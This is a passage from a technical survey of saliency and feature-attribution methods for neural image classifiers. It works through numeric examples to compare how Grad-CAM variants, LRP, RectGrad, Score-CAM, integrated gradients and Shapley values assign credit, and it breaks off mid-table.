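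Users can also choose the rival class. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) present Contrast-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that differentiates a loss between the predicted class P and a chosen class Q. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, also try to answer "Why P rather than Q?" This is useful after a mistake because users can compare the wrong prediction with the correct class.

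The answer depends heavily on the rival class. If we add a third class, "car", with a constant logit of 0 and set all three features to 1, breed A has a probability of 0.727, breed B 0.268 and the car 0.005.

| Score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of A against B | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-odds of A against car | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of A | 0.397 | −0.195 | 0.011 |

Fur doesn't help distinguish the breeds, but it is the most important feature for ruling out a car. The probability gradient gives it almost nothing because the car's probability is already close to zero. This is a form of saturation, and it can hide a feature that matters. If we remove the fur (c = 0), the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.67, a larger drop than we would expect from the derivative of 0.011.

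The log-odds of A against the car have the same gradient as the logit of A. Any logit map can therefore be read as comparing the class with an imaginary rival whose logit never changes. That comparison may be useful to someone who wants to know where the network detects signs of a dog. But training never defines the rival, so adding g to every logit changes the comparison without changing the network's behaviour.

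### Comparing finished maps

Some methods compute attributions for several classes and then compare them. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) developed one such method for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They had made LRP maps for each photograph's three most likely classes, and another for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The maps for a given photograph were almost identical on all three networks they tried. They attributed this to the pattern of active units, which is the same whichever class is being explained.

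Their contrastive version subtracts a map for the opposite concept, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra", and keeps only the positive values. One way to represent "non-zebra" is to send the zebra's score back through all the other classes. For the two breeds, LRP divides A's score of 5 into 2, 0 and 3. Sending the same 5 back through B gives 0, 1.25 and 3.75. The differences are 2, −1.25 and −0.75, so the final map is (2, 0, 0). This map correctly drops fur, but it also discards the evidence against A.

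The cancellation is only approximate, because the values in both maps must add up to the same total. For breed B, whose score is 4, the first map is (0, 1, 3) and the second is (1.6, 0, 2.4). Fur keeps a value of 0.6, although it favours neither breed.

Gupta and Arora make the classes compete for each pixel. They compute gradient times input for every logit, which gives each class a map. A pixel with a positive value stays in a class's map only if no other class gives it a higher value, and a pixel with a negative value stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to 0. Gupta and Arora had noticed that on a handwritten 3, the maps for several digits all showed the whole 3. They wanted to filter out such incidental features, partly to pass tests that compare maps from trained and randomised networks.

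The competition decides which pixels stay, but those that stay keep their original logit attribution. If we add 5a to both breeds' logits, A still wins feature a, but the feature's attribution rises from 2 to 7, so the shift still affects the method. The verbal definition and the published algorithm also treat ties differently. Both breeds give fur a vote of 3. The definition removes fur because it requires a higher vote than every other class, while the algorithm keeps it because an equal vote is enough.

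### Why the logarithm matters only along a path

Lerma and Lucas suggest the log of the probability as another score to differentiate. At a single image, this makes no difference to the map, because

∂(log p_c)/∂x = (1/p_c)·∂p_c/∂x

The factor 1/p_c is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map for display removes it. Taking the logarithm also does not stop the gradient from vanishing as p_c approaches 1.

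Integrated gradients add up derivatives from many images on the way from the reference input, and 1/p_c is different at each of them. Stages where the class is still improbable count for much more with the logarithm. Suppose the network responds only to feature u over the first half of the path, and only to feature v over the second. The first half raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.1, and the second half from 0.1 to 0.9. By completeness, the features receive these contributions:

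| Score | Contribution of u | Contribution of v |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Log of the probability | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Log-odds against all other classes together | 2.40 | 4.39 |

v is almost nine times as important as u when the score is the probability, but u is slightly more important when the score is the logarithm of the probability, because u multiplied the probability by 10 and v by only 9. All three rows are correct descriptions of their scores, so anyone who publishes such a map has to say which score it explains.

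Lerma and Lucas illustrate the difference with one image and VGG19. Switching from the probability to its logarithm barely changed the Grad-CAM map, but it did change the map from RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that collects gradients along a path. They describe their tests as preliminary, and with few exceptions they saw no noticeable difference between the maps for the two scores.

### Can probability gradients be manipulated too?

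Srinivas and Fleuret concede in an appendix that gradients of the loss are also unreliable. Their example adds a small, fast wave to the loss:

L̃(x) = L(x) + ε·sin(m·x)

For a single pixel, the wave changes the loss L by at most ε and its derivative by up to m·ε. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the derivative can change by 10. The probability of the correct class is exp(−L), so it changes by at most about 0.1 per cent, while its gradient can change completely. Two networks with nearly the same probabilities can therefore have very different saliency maps for that probability.

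This objection is weaker than the one against logits. Adding g to every logit changes the map without changing any probability, whereas the wave does affect the output slightly, and the derivative describes that effect correctly. Where the wave rises most steeply, moving the pixel by 0.00001 raises the loss by about 0.0001 more than it would without the wave, as the changed derivative predicts. A larger move soon reverses the effect. The wave is a case of gradient fluctuation, and SmoothGrad removes it, since noise of only 0.01 multiplies its height by exp(−5,000). The same averaging leaves the teapot in a logit map intact, because the gradient of v·x is v at every noisy copy.

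Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss gradient is close to zero on confident images, where noise from training could easily be larger than the signal. That would be a serious problem if the noise entered after the softmax, but training changes the network's weights, so the noise reaches the loss through the logits and the softmax shrinks it along with the signal. In the two-breed example, suppose the noise adds 0.1 to the log-odds derivative for feature a, whose correct value is 2. The error in the probability gradient is 5 per cent at both a = 1 and a = 5, even though the gradient is about 1,600 times smaller at a = 5.

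## The view that backpropagation itself is at fault

Choosing a different score changes where the backward pass starts, but not how it gets from there to the pixels. Kim and colleagues locate the fault in that propagation. Their method, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), keeps the score and changes the backward pass at each ReLU. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no backward pass.

### How the background reaches the map

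Kim and colleagues considered the saturation and fluctuation explanations unproven. They argued instead that irrelevant background passes through the network's ReLUs, and that the backward pass then multiplies the background's small gradients layer by layer until they appear in the saliency map.

To compare the importance of background and object, they ran an experiment called feature-map occlusion. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and outlined the object in each. Then they blanked out activations inside the network in random order, at either background or object positions. As they went, they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the class minus the largest logit among the other nine. The margin is a good measure because anything added equally to all the logits cancels. They averaged the results over 50 random orders. Blanking out the object's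 activations affected the margin more than blanking out the background's.

They then looked at the activations of several images and saw that the network kept or dropped background and object features to a similar degree. But they inspected these activations only by eye and left it to later work to measure how often the units fire, so no measurement yet supports the central claim that networks don't filter features by relevance. The occlusion result also shows only that the background matters less than the object. It doesn't rule out a small effect, which would be enough to justify a nonzero derivative.

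For the backward pass, Kim and colleagues plotted the gradient at successive layers of Inception V4, a later relative of the network that recognised the reflex camera. Background gradients could be relatively small near the output and then grew towards the input. They attributed this growth to repeated multiplication, but that explanation is incomplete because the object's gradients go through the same layers. Suppose the background's gradient starts at a tenth of the object's. If every layer doubles both, it stays at a tenth. It catches up only if it grows faster. If each layer multiplies the background's gradient by 2 and the object's by 1.5, the two are about equal after eight layers. Kim and colleagues do not say why the background's gradient should grow faster.

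The multiplication also follows the chain rule, so it gives the correct derivative. Their argument against backpropagation is that the derivative is the wrong way to show what a decision is based on.

### Four rules for passing a ReLU

RectGrad builds on two older methods, deconvolution (Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, 2014) and guided backpropagation (Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, 2014). All three run an ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. Let z be the input to a ReLU, a = max(z, 0) its activation, and R the signal from the layer above. Each method passes R down if a condition holds, and otherwise passes 0.

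| Method | Condition for passing R |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |
| RectGrad | a·R > τ |

Here is what the four rules do to four units, with a RectGrad threshold τ of 1:

| z | a | R | a·R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
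| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues set τ at each layer to a chosen percentile of the products a·R, rather than to a fixed value, so that the signal cannot die out before it reaches the pixels. Their comparisons on ImageNet use the 98th percentile, so about 2 per cent of the units in a layer pass any signal back. At the input, they multiply the signal at each pixel by the pixel's value and set negative results to 0.

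They justify multiplying activation by gradient with a small linear model, a1 + 10·a2 − 100·a3 + 1000·a4, with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0. Choosing the largest activation would select a1, which adds only 3. Choosing the largest gradient would select a4, which is zero and adds nothing. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad selects a2, the unit that raises the output most. It ignores a3, which has the largest effect, because that effect is negative.

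With a threshold of 0, RectGrad's rule reduces to that of guided backpropagation, because an activation a is never negative and so a·R > 0 exactly when a and R are both positive. Adding a tiny positive number ε to the activation gives the deconvolution rule instead, because a + ε is always positive and so (a + ε)·R > 0 exactly when R > 0. For the finished maps to match too, the older methods also need RectGrad's last step, which multiplies by the pixel values and removes negative results.

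The percentile the user chooses can greatly change which features appear in the map. On photographs of cabbage butterflies, Kim and colleagues saw little change between the 20th and 80th percentiles. They suspect that most activations are 0, which would keep τ near 0 over that range and make RectGrad nearly the same as guided backpropagation. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

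*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, objects that deconvolution and guided backpropagation cannot identify negative influences on the output. They can also miss positive ones. In the two-input network from the beginning, y = 1 − h with h = max(0, 1 − i1 − i2), raising either input at i1 = i2 = 0.3 raises the output, and the plain gradient is correctly 1 for each. But the inputs raise y by lowering h, and y falls as h rises, so the signal reaching the ReLU is −1. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and RectGrad with a threshold of 0 or more block this signal and return a blank map. At i1 = i2 = 1, where the output has saturated, all four methods return blank maps, so none of the new rules deals with saturation.

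### Maps that redraw the photograph

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce crisp outlines instead of the speckle seen in plain gradient maps. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) noticed that the outlines hardly changed when they computed the maps for a different class. They proved that in one kind of network the guided map is approximately a copy of the input image.

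That network has a single convolutional layer, followed by a layer that computes the logits, and all its weights are random. Each hidden unit reads a small patch y of the image through a filter w, the list of weights it applies to the patch. With guided backpropagation, a filter contributes to the map only if w·y > 0, which means that it points to the same side as the patch. Random filters point in all directions equally often, so when one averages the contributing filters, their sideways parts cancel and only the direction of the patch remains:

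E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/|y|

Here 1(...) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, c is the standard deviation of the weights, and |y| is the length of y. The class affects the result only through the weights from the hidden units to its logit. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, and their average is the same for every class.

The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative weights, so the filters cancel on average and the map is noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this network, because it includes filters that point away from the patch. But many networks have max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small window. That activation usually belongs to an active unit, so max-pooling mostly excludes the filters that point away from the patch, and deconvolution then recovers the image too, though less perfectly.

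The copy of the image is good only if the network has enough filters, and fewer are needed when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that with filters covering 3 by 3 colour pixels, at most about a thousand are needed for an error below 0.1. A network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, gave a poorer copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Their argument for trained networks is less rigorous. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, they found that the weights into two units of the first fully connected layer had very similar histograms. They inferred that backpropagating from any unit in that layer gives nearly the same map, whichever class is being explained. But two sets of weights can have the same histogram even if the large weights belong to different inputs, so this inference needs experimental support.

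The experiments support it. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues made maps for two random classes, and the two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with either modified rule. They also made invisible changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two stayed almost the same. In the trained network, guided backpropagation omitted the photograph's edgeless patches and other patterns that the convolutional layers filter out, which is why Nie and colleagues speak of partial recovery.

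### Does RectGrad escape the proof?

Kim and colleagues replied that RectGrad does not meet the assumptions of this analysis. Its condition uses the product of activation and gradient, which does not follow a Gaussian distribution, and its threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the adversarial test on Inception V4. RectGrad's maps often changed considerably, and in the examples they show, only RectGrad's maps fitted the new labels. In some cases its maps barely changed, but the other methods' maps barely changed either.

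The point about the Gaussian distribution does not help, because the distribution of the product does not matter here. In the random network with one hidden layer, the product for a unit is (w·y)·R, which depends on the filter only through w·y. Two filters that are mirror images about the direction of y have the same w·y, so for a given R they both pass the threshold or both fail it. Their components perpendicular to y cancel as before, and what remains again points along the patch. A high threshold does leave fewer filters to average.

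Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a theorem of this kind that requires only that the random weights average zero and have no preferred direction. It covers any rule that drops parts of the backward signal and thereby raises that signal's inner product with the activations below. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are such rules. Like the original theorem, their theorem concerns an untrained network with one hidden layer.

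*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested trained networks more directly. For 200 ImageNet images, it compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, on a similarity scale where identical maps score 1. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and RectGrad (at the 98th percentile) scored close to 1, while the methods that did respond to the class scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The maps from the first three methods also barely changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the network's later layers. Of the tested methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT responded properly.

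Swapping the class while keeping the image gives stronger evidence than the adversarial test because it leaves the network's activations unchanged. An adversarial image changes the activations as well as the predicted class. RectGrad's conditions depend on the activations, so its map can change even if it doesn't depend on the class.

Sixt and colleagues prove why the class disappears from the maps for the form of LRP that passes down only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). Five layers down, these become (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the maps are nearly identical. Repeated mixing with positive shares has this effect in all but some special cases, whereas negative shares can keep the two classes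 distinct. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed in the same way.

Gu, Yang and Tresp found that their LRP maps for different classes looked alike, and attributed this to the pattern of active units. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation and find that subtracting one such map from another does not restore the lost information. The proof does not apply to RectGrad, whose rule is not linear, so its failure must have another cause.

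RectGrad did well in a test by Kim and colleagues, who replaced the CIFAR-10 pixels each method rated least important and then retrained the network. Lower scores mean the network lost less accuracy. RectGrad scored 0.338, DeepLIFT 0.393, the plain gradient 0.446 and a random choice of pixels 0.444. When they replaced the most important pixels instead, RectGrad's lead over gradient times input was tiny (0.5385 against 0.5408, where lower is again better). Both results are compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 image contains one object, so a map can find the useful pixels without distinguishing between classes. Zheng and colleagues suggest reading such maps as a display of the input information the network uses rather than as a rating of each pixel.

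### Dark objects

RectGrad's last step, which multiplies the signal by the pixel's value, causes a separate problem. Brocki and Chung (2020) point out in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* that this gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, however much the network relies on it. They put a black square on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect the square. The network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, which it could only have done by using the square, yet RectGrad assigned exactly 0 to every pixel in the square.

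The same happened with sunglasses in photographs of faces, where RectGrad marked the area around the lenses instead. Rescaling the pixel values only moves the problem to another colour. Many networks take inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 is medium grey, and on ResNet-50 the maps suppressed the grey plumage of great grey owls. Kim and colleagues had scaled their CIFAR-10 images to the range −1 to 1, so medium grey pixels got no attribution there either.

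Brocki and Chung left out the multiplication, which brought back the square and improved the maps of the sunglasses and the owls. Their version keeps the thresholds at the ReLUs, so the objection that the map ignores the class still applies. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black reference also give black pixels a score of 0, because both multiply by a number that is 0 for those pixels.

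### Score-CAM

Wang and colleagues argue that the average gradients Grad-CAM uses to weight its activation grids can vanish because of saturation. They also argue that these gradients can lead to "false confidence", where a grid has a high weight even though the part of the image it marks contributes little to the score.

Their example uses three activation grids from one photograph, with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. They masked the photograph with each grid in turn, leaving only the highlighted part visible, and measured how much the class score rose. The grid with the largest weight, which marked the animal's head, raised the score least.

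The example does not prove that the gradient was wrong. A Grad-CAM weight is the effect per unit of activation, and the map multiplies it by the activation. If the first grid's activations add up to 10 and the third's to 100, their contributions are 0.35 and 2.1, so even in a linear network the grid with the lower weight can contribute more. Wang and colleagues say only that averaging the gradients, together with vanishing gradients, may be the cause.

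Score-CAM replaces the gradient with the masking experiment. It enlarges each activation grid A_k to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a mask H_k. It multiplies the image x by the mask, runs the network on the result, and compares the score with that of a reference image x′:

w_k = S_c(H_k·x) − S_c(x′)

The map is the sum of the grids weighted by w_k, with negative values set to 0.

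This can deal with saturation. In the two-input network with output min(1, i1 + i2), showing either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so both get a positive weight although both derivatives are 0 at i1 = i2 = 1. But the experiment shows the network one grid at a time and can miss features that work only together. If the output is max(0, i1 + i2 − 1), either input alone leaves it at 0, so neither stands out from an irrelevant feature, although the plain gradient at i1 = i2 = 1 is 1 for both.

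The method also takes much more computation than Grad-CAM. It runs the network once for every grid, which means 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Dropping gradients does not remove the question of which score to use. Wang and colleagues recommend the probability, because the size of a logit varies unpredictably between runs. For a photograph with a dog and a cat, logits made the map for "tiger cat" highlight both animals, while probabilities separated them. Yet their published algorithm uses the logit and then applies a softmax across the grids:

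α_k = exp(w_k) / (exp(w_1) + exp(w_2) + ...)

This softmax is taken over grids rather than classes, so adding a function g to every logit can change the weights even though the network's probabilities stay the same, because g can take a different value on each masked image. The reference image's score is the same for every grid and cancels, so the reference has no effect in this version. All the weights are positive, so a grid that counts against the class still brightens the map. With probabilities in place of logits, the w_k differ by at most 1, so no grid can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another.

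Score-CAM also assumes that the network's response to a masked image is informative about the original image. The masked parts fade towards a pixel value of 0, which is black or, if the image has been normalised in the usual way, an average colour. The resulting images are unlike the photographs the network was trained on.

In the tests that Wang and colleagues ran on VGG-16, Score-CAM came out ahead of Grad-CAM on every measure.

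| Measure | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the score with half the pixels muted (lower is better) | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| Images whose score rose with half the pixels muted (higher is better) | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 48.1% | 63.7% |

The plain gradient put 41.3 per cent of its map inside the box and integrated gradients 44.7 per cent. The first two measures favour Score-CAM because they test a map by masking the image, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its weights. The third gives a higher score to maps that fall on the object, whether or not the network relied on the object.

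### Searching for the regions that matter

More recent gradient-free methods test regions in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that these searches now perform best on tests that add or remove regions and track the score. They count Score-CAM among the methods that do not directly measure how regions affect the output. This seems harsh, since Score-CAM does run the network on masked images, but it never checks the combined map.

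A greedy search starts with everything hidden and repeatedly reveals whichever remaining region raises the score most. Ranking all 64 regions that Gu and colleagues use for classification takes 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 runs. Like Score-CAM, the search can still miss two regions that help only together. Gu and colleagues' own method, TRACE, therefore samples sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the sets with the highest scores, and samples more like them. In a test of hallucinated objects on two models that answer questions about images, a single mask found this way repaired 94.4 and 96.0 per cent of cases.

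These methods still need a reference image to fill the hidden regions, and they usually use a probability as the score. A set of regions that TRACE finds produces a high score by itself, but the network does not necessarily rely on it when processing the whole image. The same is true of the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found.

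## Whether sensitivity and contribution are different questions

When both inputs of the network min(1, i1 + i2) are 1, its gradient map is blank. Sundararajan and colleagues count such blanks as errors. The gradient violates their Sensitivity axiom, which is about contribution despite its name, because it compares the image with a reference input. Local sensitivity depends only on the image. Shrikumar and colleagues also consider methods without a reference input limited, because they describe the output at one point and ignore how it behaves over a range.

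Ancona and colleagues argue that measuring local sensitivity and measuring contribution are two different tasks, which they call *local* and *global* attribution. Local methods describe how the output responds to infinitesimally small changes around the image. Global methods describe a feature's effect on the output compared with a reference input.

Someone who wants to alter the score with a small change needs the local answer. Ancona and colleagues give adversarial examples as an application. An engineer who wants to know whether slight camera noise could change a result also needs the local answer. The global answer explains what produced the score, which Ancona and colleagues think is what people usually want from an explanation.

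*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) later recommended comparing local and global explanations separately, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) sorts methods into the same two groups. The terms are easy to misread, because many papers call any explanation of a single prediction "local". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the word in that sense and applies it to integrated gradients.

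The distinction between sensitivity and contribution justifies the plain gradient, but not gradient times input, which Ancona and colleagues class as a global method. The zero derivative on the saturated network is an error only when someone multiplies it by the input and presents the product as that input's share of the score.

### Redundant inputs and necessary inputs

People who agree to measure contribution can still disagree about how to divide it among the inputs. Shrikumar et al. and Sundararajan et al. both illustrated this in 2017 with the function min(i1, i2). If i1 is the number of bicycle frames and i2 the number of pairs of wheels, the output is the number of bicycles you can build. For example, one frame and three pairs of wheels make one bicycle.

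The table compares this function with the saturated network. In both cases, the reference is (0, 0) and the output is 1. Each pair lists the result for i1, then i2.

| Measure | min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1) | min(i1, i2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fall in output on removing only this input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Output on keeping only this input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
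| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Either input is enough in the first function, while both are necessary in the second. The methods in the last four rows are complete, since each pair adds up to 1. All four handle the saturation in the first function, but they still disagree about the bicycle.

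Integrated gradients give the frame, i1, all the credit because they are computed along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On that line i1 is the smaller input, so the output rises only with i1. Sundararajan and colleagues call i1 the critical variable and consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one division of credit over the other. Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to credit a single input when both are relevant.

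Crediting the frame makes sense to someone who wants to know which part was scarce, but the credit can jump from one part to the other when the input barely changes. Integrated gradients give (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99), while the Shapley value moves only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495). Averaging along a path therefore doesn't always prevent such jumps.

### The Shapley value

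The Shapley value, introduced in a 1953 paper on game theory by Lloyd Shapley, divides what a group achieves among its members. To apply it to a score, one starts at the reference input, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the change in the score when it is added. The credit depends on the order, so one averages over all possible orders.

If the frame arrives first, it adds nothing, and the wheels then add one bicycle. If the wheels arrive first, the frame gets the credit. Each part therefore averages 0.5. In symbols, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. For two features, the Shapley value of the first is

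φ_1 = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket is the effect of keeping only feature 1, and the second is the effect of removing it from the full input, so each Shapley value in the table is the average of the "keeping" and "removing" rows. With more features, the average also includes every intermediate combination.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and so 10,000! possible orders. They add that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients need.

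Using fewer features and sampling the orders reduces the computation. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treated each activation grid in a late layer of VGG16 as one feature and weighted the grids by their Shapley values. They then faded out the parts of each photograph that were unimportant according to the resulting map. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the class probability fell on average by 22.9 per cent with one random order, 17.5 per cent with ten and 16.7 per cent with a hundred. A smaller fall is better, so most of the benefit came from the first ten orders.

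The user also has to decide what "absent" means, because a network needs a value for every feature. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022) describes two common rules. The *observational* rule averages the output over data in which the present features have their actual values. The *interventional* rule fixes the present features and treats the absent features as independent of them.

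These rules can give different answers even for a trivial network. Suppose the output is x1, the network ignores x2, and the two features are always equal in the data, with an average of 0. At x1 = x2 = 1, the observational rule gives v({2}) = 1, because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so each feature gets 0.5. The interventional rule gives v({2}) = 0, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Only the second answer is faithful to the network, which never uses x2. But the interventional rule evaluates the network on combinations such as x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, which never occur in the data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar combinations could produce misleading attributions.

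### How RevealCancel finds the second input

Shrikumar and colleagues use one ReLU to compute min(i1, i2) as i1 − h, where h = ReLU(i1 − i2). At (1, 3), the input to the ReLU is −2, so h is 0, as it was at the reference. Since h hasn't changed, the Rescale rule passes nothing back through it. But h stayed at 0 only because the −3 from i2 outweighed the +1 from i1.

RevealCancel treats the positive and negative parts of the change as two players and gives each its Shapley value:

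Δh⁺ = ½ · [ReLU(1) − ReLU(0)] + ½ · [ReLU(1 − 3) − ReLU(−3)] = 0.5

Δh⁻ = ½ · [ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0)] + ½ · [ReLU(1 − 3) − ReLU(1)] = −0.5

i1 raises h by 0.5 and i2 lowers it by 0.5. Since the output is i1 − h, i1 contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and i2 contributes 0.5.

The rule stays fast because it has only two players at each ReLU, however many pixels the image has. As a result, it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network.

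RevealCancel can also bring back noise. If a unit stays off because its input is only weak noise, the Rescale rule gives that input no credit, but RevealCancel may credit its positive and negative parts. On simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. Their explanation is that the convolutional units act as pattern detectors, so when one stays off, its pattern is probably absent from the input.

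### When one number per feature is too few

Ancona and colleagues show that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. A method satisfies their property *Sensitivity-n* if, for any n features, the attributions add up to the drop in the score from removing those features together. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that none of the five methods they compare satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

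Attributions cannot always match the effect of removing each part alone and also add up to the effect of removing the parts together. Removing a bicycle's frame loses one bicycle, and so does removing its wheels, so each attribution would have to be 1. Removing both also loses only one bicycle, so the attributions would have to add up to 1, not 2. In the saturated network, removing either input alone changes nothing, so each attribution would have to be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so they would have to add up to 1.

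A third number, for the two inputs together, solves the problem:

| Function | i1 alone | i2 alone | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(i1, i2) at (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley value divides the joint part equally. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects that an equal split ignores the geometry of the change from one input to the other. Splitting each input's change into equal steps and averaging over all orders of the steps shows the effect of that geometry. With one step per input, the frame and the wheels each get 0.5. With two steps each, the frame gets 0.67 and the wheels 0.33. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches the (1, 0) of integrated gradients. The two methods therefore differ in how finely they mix the changes.

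*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) assigns attributions to groups of features instead of dividing them among individual features. It proves that attributions to individual features cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped attributions. Choosing the groups is difficult because even 20 features can form more than a million of them.

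### What contributions cannot reveal

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that these predictions can fail completely.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and *linear*, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two scores equal the sum of its attributions for each score. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include functions with enough linear pieces, as neural networks easily do. Under these conditions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

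Three functions of one feature show how this happens. The reference is x = 0 and the input is x = 1.

| Score | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Contribution of x | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| min(x, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(2x, 1.5 − x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Completeness requires a contribution of 0.5 in every row, but a small increase in x raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

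Suppose we use only the contribution to predict whether a slight increase in x raises or lowers the score. The contribution is the same for the first and third functions, so any rule based on it predicts "raises" with the same probability p for both. The prediction is right with probability p on the first function and 1 − p on the third, so its average accuracy over the two is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

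Adding features does not make contribution depend on sensitivity if the score is a sum of separate functions, such as u(x1) + w(x2). Integrated gradients and SHAP with the interventional rule are linear, so they can treat the two terms separately. They give x1 no credit for w, which does not depend on x1, and by completeness they give it all of u's change. The contribution of x1 is therefore u(x1) − u(x1′), where x1′ is the reference value, however u behaves between or just beyond those two points.

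The same calculation explains why complete methods often agree. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. They can differ only when features interact, as the frame and the wheels do.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three practical tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features it uses spuriously, and *recourse*, or telling someone what to change to get a different decision. A loan applicant whose income contributed positively to the score may not know whether a slightly higher income would help.

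### What the theorem leaves open

The contributions are still correct, since all three functions rose by 0.5 between the reference and the input. But the theorem shows that this rise is poor evidence about sensitivity, which supports the distinction Ancona and colleagues drew between sensitivity and contribution.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is linear but not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues identify cases where the gradient succeeds and methods that are both complete and linear fail. The slopes in the table above distinguish the three functions, but they do not show how much the input contributed to the score. Extending the third function's slope of −1 back to x = 0 predicts a score of 1.5, while the actual score there is 0.

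The result also concerns what a method can guarantee across a whole class of models. If we know that a model is linear, dividing each contribution by the change in its feature gives the exact slope. A trained network might be more regular than the worst functions in its class. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested methods on image data, all of them performed close to random guessing, including those the theorem does not cover.

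Their advice is to define the task first and then query the model directly. Running the three functions at 0.95 and 1.05 settles which way each one moves:

| Score | At x = 0.95 | At x = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0.475 | 0.525 |
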